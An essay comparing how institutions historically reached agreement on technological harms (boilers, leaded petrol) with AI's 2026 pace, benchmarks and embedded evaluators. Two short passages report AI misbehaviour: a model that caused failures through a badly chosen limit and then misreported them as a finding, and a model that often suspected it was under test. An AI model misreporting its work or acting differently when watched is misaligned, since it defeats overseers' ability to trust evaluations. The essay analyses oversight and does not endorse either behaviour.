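In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers who used steam power founded an association to inspect members' boilers, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". By 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers, and the inspected boilers probably belonged to the more careful owners. Inspectors could not shut down a dangerous boiler. The chairman of the parliamentary committee that rejected compulsory inspection in 1871 also sat on the association's committee.

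The government did not want responsibility for boilers either, and in the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that it belonged to the other. That left explosions to coroners' inquests, where juries with no engineering knowledge almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. In 1869 an Oxford jury asked for a scientific investigation of an explosion, but the coroner said he had no authority to pay for one.

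Deaths fell anyway, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 51 a year between 1878 and 1881, while the number of boilers grew. Bartrip suggests several possible reasons, including private inspection, better riveting and the switch from wrought iron to steel.

### Disasters, better machines, lobbies and capable officials

Focusing events such as disasters explain the timing of laws better than their content. After the *Moselle* exploded in 1838, Congress quickly passed a law with almost no technical standards. After Armagh, Parliament could require a proven remedy because the Board of Trade had been recommending one for twelve years. Disasters did not always lead to laws, and no law followed for twenty years after a British boiler explosion killed 29 people in 1862. Some measures, including the factory Acts and the production limit of 1942, did not follow a disaster. Looking only at disasters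 that came just before a law therefore overstates their effect.

Maturing technology often reduced the harm before any effective law did. The rate of steamboat explosions fell sharply before the 1838 Act, and the number of railway passenger deaths fell sharply before the 1889 Act. The fall in deaths from land boilers also suggests this. But better machines do not explain why people came to agree on a cause, and the 1852 Act probably reduced steamboat explosions beyond the existing trend. Maturing technology can also increase harm. Leaded petrol put more lead into the air as more people bought cars.

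The influence of organised interests is clearest in the harms that Parliament left alone. The railway Act of 1889 gave passengers automatic brakes but did not address the couplings that were killing railway workers. Parliament also protected passengers better than workers from boiler explosions. Class cannot fully explain this, because Parliament did protect workers in mines and textile mills. Each of those groups worked in a single industry, while boiler explosions were scattered across many, and no trade union took up the issue until the mid-1870s.

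Interests can also push for reform, especially when they combine with an event. *Explanations for Law Reform* (Rubin, 1987) examines the British campaign against the Munitions of War Act of 1915, which banned strikes in arms factories. A few radical writers began the campaign. In October 1915 the authorities jailed three shipwrights, workers on the Clyde threatened a general strike, and Parliament amended the Act in January 1916. By then the campaigners were arguing that the Act harmed the whole nation, not only one class. Rubin concludes that ideas, movements or events alone are not enough to explain reform.

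State capacity comes closest to being necessary for recovery. The unpaid mill visitors of 1802 achieved little, as did the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who were paid in fees by owners. Both systems improved once inspectors had salaries and clear powers. But the Railway Inspectorate was competent for decades before Parliament acted on its advice, and the departments that avoided responsibility for land boilers did so even though they employed capable engineers. Several causes usually operated together, so six cases are too few to rank them more exactly.

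### Leaded petrol

All six cases ended in at least a partial recovery, so they are a biased sample. The features they share might be just as common among failures. The leaded petrol case is a useful check because it began with a focusing event, a public conference and a committee of experts, and still went wrong.

Tetraethyl lead is a fuel additive that prevents "knocking", which happens when fuel explodes too early in an engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States on 1 February 1923. The next year, several workers who made the additive went violently insane and died. According to The Nation's *8,500 Years of LEAD…*, New York's Board of Health banned the petrol in 1924. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference for later that month.

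In the US Public Health Service's official record, *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, put the deaths so far at 11 to 15. He also pointed out that the Surgeon General could not ban leaded petrol, or even spend public money investigating it, without an Act of Congress. Federal officials would have had full authority over petrol if it had been a food.

Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the Ethyl Corporation, then said the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show an actual hazard. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) treats this offer as the decisive moment of the conference. A hospital doctor proposed the opposite rule, that the petrol should stay off the market until someone had shown it was not poisonous. His rule would have made the company bear the cost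 of waiting for evidence, instead of leaving the public to bear the risk as Kehoe's did.

The conference asked for an expert committee. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if proper regulations controlled it. They stressed that they had studied few people for a short time, and that slow poisoning might appear later. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Their conclusion was defensible given the evidence they had, and Nriagu concedes that the critics had little evidence. But newspapers widely reported that the committee had cleared leaded petrol, and sales resumed in June 1926. On Kehoe's advice, the Public Health Service left further research to the industry.

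Ethyl adopted the safety measures the committee suggested for its factories. Deaths in a factory had an obvious place and cause, while any harm to the public would be slow and spread across the country.

For the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research on that wider danger. It built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all but one dollar a year of his salary. In 1966 he told a Senate hearing that his laboratory had done most of the work on lead in the general population, with money from the additive's makers and distributors. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* describes such scientists as guardians of the criteria for judging whether lead was harmful.

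The research did not have to be fraudulent to delay agreement. Kehoe measured the lead in ordinary people and treated the typical amount as natural. By then industrial lead had reached almost everyone, so he had no unexposed people to compare them with. Henderson had noticed a small version of this problem in 1925, when Kehoe reported that his control animals, which were supposed to be free of lead, had absorbed it too. Kehoe also counted only illness that a doctor would recognise as lead poisoning, so any subtler damage would not appear in his results.

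In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson found an independent baseline by using evidence from the earth's chemistry to estimate how much lead people would carry without industry. He concluded that Americans carried at least a hundred times as much. He estimated that pre-industrial air held 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, compared with about 1 in the cities of his day. Kehoe's estimate of a safe level was 100, or 200,000 times Patterson's natural level. These figures refuted the idea that typical levels were natural and therefore safe, though they did not prove that city air was making people ill.

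Agreement still came slowly. In the early 1970s Americans were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in petrol, and in 1975 a defender of the additive wrote that the search for evidence against it had "produced nothing of substance". The United States, China and India had all stopped using leaded petrol by 2002. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used it less than twenty years before sales ended worldwide. Algeria, the last of them, ran out in July 2021, 97 years after the factory deaths. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports a UN estimate that the phase-out prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year.

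### Conditions for agreeing on the facts

Four conditions held in most of the recoveries. For decades, leaded petrol met only one of them, publication. Because the conditions come from these cases, only new cases can test them properly. The conditions concern agreement on facts, which does not guarantee a law. British railways, for example, met all four for about eighteen years before Parliament acted.

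- *An independent party able to look.* Someone can examine the mill, machine or data without the owner's permission, and does not earn more by giving a favourable answer. The test is to ask who pays the examiner and who can refuse entry. Kehoe fails it, and so do the steamboat inspectors of 1838. A boiler insurer comes closer to passing, because it loses money if it approves a bad boiler. The Smyth Report is an exception among the recoveries, since the Army commissioned it and outsiders could not check it.
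- *A measure that is hard to dispute.* Two people with opposite interests should get the same result when they apply it. They would with a water-pressure test or a reliable birth certificate. They would not with a surgeon's opinion of a child's "strength and appearance", or with a "normal" level of lead that depends on who chose the comparison.
- *Publication.* Everyone who has to accept the rule can read the evidence for it and quote it against its authors. In 1942 that meant a few hundred officials at most, so the economists' memoranda were enough. The Franklin Institute's 500 copies were too few for the steamboat trade. The Public Health Service published both the conference record and the committee's report on leaded petrol, so publication is clearly not sufficient.
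- *Time for repeated correction.* People can revise the rule or the evidence at least once before the technology has changed too much for the old evidence to apply. The test is to compare the time between revisions with the time between major changes in the technology. Parliament revised the factory laws several times between 1833 and 1853, while mills changed slowly enough for inspectors to learn from each version. The economists of 1942 raised their estimate for the following year within six months. By contrast, the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling on children's access to websites relied on a finding about filtering software that was already five years old.

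## Is AI changing faster than the earlier technologies did?

What AI models can do, how widely people use them and how much they alter work and output can each change at a different speed. Whether institutions will have time to correct their rules depends on which of these changes they have to keep up with. On American rivers, steamboat builders had settled on one basic engine design by the late 1830s while traffic kept growing, so inspectors faced more and more boilers of a familiar kind. With AI, the models' capabilities are changing fastest, while use has spread more slowly and the effect on total output is still small.

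### What models can do

One of the sharpest jumps was on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Whether AI has "solved" the test depends on the setup, because the same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard one, though even that score came only eight months after the launch.

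A single test can mislead, because developers sometimes train models for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. Scores have risen faster since late 2024, when developers began to release models that reason before they answer, and Fable 5.2 was above even that faster trend. They added that this result was "just one data point".

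People disagree about whether progress is still speeding up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, at a different time, and the industry as a whole is not continually accelerating. Nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse, but the distinction matters to anyone writing rules, because a legislature can plan for a fast, steady pace more easily than for one that keeps increasing.

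The best evidence of a recent acceleration concerns a narrower skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. It used eight problems in AI research, such as improving how a language model is trained, and gave each model up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. The models only proposed experiments, and the same separate coding agent carried them out in every run. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and each model was compared with the best human attempt. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 40 ÷ 20, or 2.

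The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Until December 2025, the leading models' multiplier had doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn found the break with a Chow test, the method Langlois and colleagues had used on steamboat explosions.

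In the same runs, models became much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality of their final results improved much more slowly. Ignoring the computing used, their scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. A model that sorted 540 of the submissions by originality found none with a component new to the research literature, though the human experts produced none either.

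TasteVal also doesn't measure how well a researcher chooses a problem worth solving, which is part of the job. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer. It is built from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences only about 77 per cent of the time, so this skill is harder to score than the efficiency of an experiment.

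### Five and a half doublings

The Communications Decency Act illustrates what a three-month doubling would mean for a court. The Supreme Court ruled on the Act about 16.5 months after President Clinton signed it, which is enough time for 5.5 doublings (16.5 ÷ 3.0). If the case had depended on how efficiently AI could run experiments, the best models on the day of the ruling would have been about 45 times (2^5.5) as efficient as those on the day the Act became law.

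The true figure could be very different. The gain would be about 10-fold at the slow end of Jaffe and Sherburn's interval and about 835-fold at the fast end. Measured by the quality of final results, the gain would be only about 2.2-fold. The three-month trend also rests on less than a year of data, so even this illustration extends the trend for longer than it has been observed.

Extending the trend over the longer recovery lags gives absurd results. Section 230 came nearly six years after the *Rumorville* statements, enough time for about 23 doublings, or a ten-million-fold gain. A model ten million times as efficient as the expert would have to match 40 hours of the expert's computing in about a hundredth of a second, which is too short to run an experiment. Over the 36 years that Americans took to regulate steamboat boilers, the gain would be a number with 44 digits. Every such trend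 has to slow eventually, and the data do not show when. Jaffe and Sherburn used their own trend in models of future AI progress, but called the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

When an institution's procedure takes two years, AI models will almost certainly have changed by the time it finishes, and nobody can say by how much.

### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

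| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion rate by July 2026 |
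| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

Forecasters made their largest errors about capability and smaller ones about use, and they were right about output. Their worst error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

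Todd scored a selection of forecasts that included his own, so the exact ranking of the groups deserves some caution. One well-known forecast, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction. It described AI automating its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

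Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the benchmarks themselves give a false picture. Forecasters often describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Naam compared the lengths projected from benchmark scores with the lengths OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Todd and Naam could both be right. People underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but anyone who treats those scores as a direct measure of working ability will overestimate what models can do in an office.

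### How quickly use and output are changing

Average doubling times allow a rough comparison with some of the earlier cases.

| What grew | Period | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel on western steamboats | 1825–40 | 3.8 years |
| Computers connected to the internet | 1989–96 | 1 year |
| American penicillin output | June 1944 to June 1945 | 5 months |
| AI computing capacity added each quarter | Since 2024 | 9 months |
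| AI performance that a dollar buys | Since 2023 | Just over 3 months |

By either measure, AI is growing faster than steamboat travel or the early internet did. Penicillin output grew at a comparable rate in the last year of the war, but doctors could cope because the drug was the same in June 1945 as it had been a year earlier, so they only had to handle a larger volume. As AI models become cheaper and more capable, people use them more and find new uses for them, which causes overload through novelty and speed as well as volume.

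Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cost of using AI to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that it fell four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. The prices of electricity and ordinary computing also fell more slowly than that of AI.

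Low prices encourage people to try AI, and Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. Handing over a whole job is harder. Epoch AI gave leading models some of its own staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one experiment, a model set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

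Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard, although two of them led Epoch's own index. Progress could still come suddenly, because a model that meets 65 per cent of a task's requirements saves a person some work, while one that meets all of them can take over the task. Epoch has already partly automated one task, making basic charts.

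National figures show even less change. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Such spending raises GDP whether or not AI turns out to be useful, so the better test is whether workers produce more per hour. Furman called the signs of that "debatable and not large".

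Studies of young workers give mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no visible fall in total employment. Both findings are consistent with employers hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Some of the decline elsewhere may therefore have other causes.

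### Do institutions have decades or years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case that AI will take decades to transform the economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products across an economy. Adoption depends on how fast people, companies and laws can change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years.

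Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also argue that benchmarks tend to measure what is easy to test, so a model that passes a bar exam may still be unable to do a lawyer's job. They conclude that governments will have time to learn, and should concentrate on making society resilient to harm instead of restricting who can build advanced models.

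In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the *AI 2027* team. They accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Both sides expected models to master most existing benchmarks soon while still failing at some everyday tasks, so the benchmark results of 2026 do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A clear rise in productivity across the economy would be much stronger evidence against it.

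William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. By their account, human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast, because developers keep adding computing power, improving their methods and running more copies. This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of research, but once that share rivals the human one, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate.

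MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that new ideas get harder to find and that physical experiments take time, but they think research effort would grow enough to outweigh both. Human institutions would not speed up to match. If history ran ten times as fast, the year in which Americans settled who would control the atomic bomb would shrink to about five weeks. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare early. They doubt that people can leave every problem to wiser AI advisers later, because some decisions would have to be made before such advisers exist. Their later essays in the series *Better Futures* (August 2025) are more about what kind of future to aim for than how fast it will come.

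The two pairs disagree most usefully about whether slow adoption elsewhere holds back AI research. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a tool, but an AI company can use its own models the day it finishes them. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their trend with an economic model of AI research to see when progress would sustain itself. They found that it would under most of the model's plausible assumptions if AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, but only under the more favourable ones if a third of the spending still went to people. Nobody has yet shown that a company can do its research without people, and TasteVal's tasks are much smaller and easier to check than the leading companies' real research.

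On present evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy as a whole, and a labour ministry can reasonably plan around the slow-moving employment figures. But some harms can happen before AI is widely adopted. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, researchers gave GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build successful attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A single criminal could do this before most businesses used AI, so an agency responsible for computer security has to follow what models can do.

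### Mathematics under strain

In mathematics, AI use and output have grown almost as fast as AI capability. Few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply there, because mathematicians need no new building or licence to use a model, and a faulty proof rarely injures anyone before somebody checks it.

Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of mathematics papers posted online before peer review that acknowledged AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). In biology the figure was 17 per cent, according to Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized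 AI tools*. All these numbers depend on what authors choose to disclose, so part of the rise may come from greater openness.

Most of these papers go first to arXiv, a website where researchers in many sciences post their work. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 028* that arXiv received about 9,900 submissions in September 2016 and 40,400 in September 2026, and that the recent surge had generated some 9,000 requests for help from its staff. In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though because October is a day longer than September, the number per day was almost unchanged. The limit may have slowed the growth in submissions without reducing their number.

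Posting a paper takes minutes, while a referee may need weeks to read one. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require authors to describe in detail how they used AI. That would help referees decide where to look for errors, but they would still have to do the checking. Computers can do some of it when authors supply a machine-checked proof, which is written so that a program can verify every step. But a valid proof may still interest no one. Torres cites a warning that paper mills, businesses that produce papers for people who need publications, will soon sell correct theorems instead of fraudulent ones. Referees could no longer reject such papers by finding a mistake.

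Mathematicians are overloaded, but they can still agree on whether a proof is valid, which is their most important reference point. They have less to guide them in deciding which results deserve attention and who should get the credit. Quanta reports that thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

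## Would the mechanisms that worked before still work at the speed of AI?

Mathematicians can still rely on proof, their most important reference point, partly because a computer can now check a proof faster than a referee can read it. In the earlier cases, people rarely established facts so quickly. The Franklin Institute needed about five years to test theories of boiler explosions, and Britain had factory laws for thirty-one years before it paid anyone to inspect the mills. Whether such mechanisms can keep up with AI depends on which steps were slow and whether anyone can speed them up.

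### Checking a proof

In October 2026 computer scientists lost one of their reference points, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, B is false or C is true", and the task is to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies the whole list. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations. The hypothesis was that every method must also take exponentially many steps on the hardest problems, at least about 2^(δ*n*) for some fixed number δ above zero. Nobody had proved it, but researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

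The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, which its AI had found. The refutation shows that, however small δ is, some method solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(δ*n) steps once the problem is large enough. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), based on an algorithm that one of its internal models had found ten days earlier.

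Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the author's honesty and reputation do not matter. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about, but that statement is usually much shorter than the proof. The steamboat inspectors' water-pressure test similarly did not depend on trusting the boiler's maker.

Working out the consequences takes longer. Many papers had shown that particular problems were hard if the hypothesis was true. Their reasoning is still valid, but it no longer supports the claim that those problems are hard, so researchers have to decide which of them to study again.

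The lattice cryptography results of 30 November 2026 needed two kinds of checking. Lattice cryptography protects messages with problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal Claude model, again with proofs in Lean. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026), one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than exponentially.

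The attack works only on certain lattices, so a valid proof was not enough to show whether a bank's encryption was safe. Experts also had to compare the attack with the systems in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack did not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

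The assessment took only days because the standards were public and exact, and the specialists had studied them for years. Anthropic had also published the papers, so the experts could check its claims themselves. In the same week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026), US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of other, unpublished discoveries. Outside cryptographers could not check those in the same way.

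Most of what governments need to know about AI cannot be checked like this. No program can verify that a model will behave well in situations its developer did not foresee, or that a company's safeguards are good enough. Even the panel's expectation that the attack will improve is a forecast that only later research can test.

### Measuring what a model can do

In the earlier cases, the slow part of measurement was developing a reliable measure. Leonard Horner's survey of children's heights took five months and still could not prove a child's age, and birth registers needed about a decade to become useful. A good measure could then last. With AI, researchers can assemble a benchmark in months, but it may not stay useful for much longer than that.

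OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI models' programming skill, in August 2024 and stopped using it eighteen months later. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real fault in one of twelve open-source software projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the fault, and writes a correction, which must pass tests that the model cannot see. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the problems, with three people checking each one.

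OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems themselves. It had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem description left out. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

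Those 82 problems are about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent, so 80.9 per cent was already close to the practical limit. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The second fault was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized about each problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifying number, produced the details of the correction, including the line numbers. Models that had been trained on a problem were also more likely to solve it, so a rising score partly reflected how much of the test was in a model's training data.

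Publication helped earlier institutions agree on facts, but it can ruin a benchmark. Reading the rules of the pressure test didn't make a steamboat owner's weak boiler stronger, but a developer can train a model on a published test, even by accident. OpenAI therefore recommends problems that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, although it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Private problems are also harder for outsiders to check. Because SWE-bench Verified is public, anyone can look up the problems OpenAI calls faulty and judge its complaint. That check matters because OpenAI also competes for high scores.

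Two groups can also test the same model and get different results. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said in October that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests of behaviour are even harder to interpret, because models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases.

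AI can speed up some of the work of maintaining a benchmark, as OpenAI's automated search for answers that models had memorized did. But OpenAI needed several rounds of human review to find the faulty tests, and by then developers had been reporting scores based on those tests for a year and a half.

### Inspectors who enter by invitation

Factory inspection started slowly because Parliament took decades to create paid inspectors with a strong right of entry. AI companies have avoided that delay by letting evaluators in voluntarily. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees.

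One of the main evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR published its findings on 5 November, a week after the work ended.

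Few readers could judge the estimate for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers of the Smyth Report were worse off, because its author worked for the government and did not list what he had left out. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and a second group of experts would be most useful for evidence of that kind.

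Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or has commercial value. The company uses embedded assessors as a substitute for publication. By October, six METR employees had company equipment and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams did. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but EconoTimes notes that the company can require redactions within agreed categories and decides for itself what falls into them.

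OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ in other ways:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers | OpenAI may not ask for a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable |
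| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The visits are short compared with the work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay from early December, with staff whom OpenAI must approve. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation board. But Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

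Critics have focused on the assessors' conversations with staff. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In 1850 Horner found nothing wrong at the mill in Earby until an anonymous letter prompted a second visit. An OpenAI employee with similar information would have to trust the company's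 own process or go outside it.

OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but judged that it fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role in particular looked like contract work.

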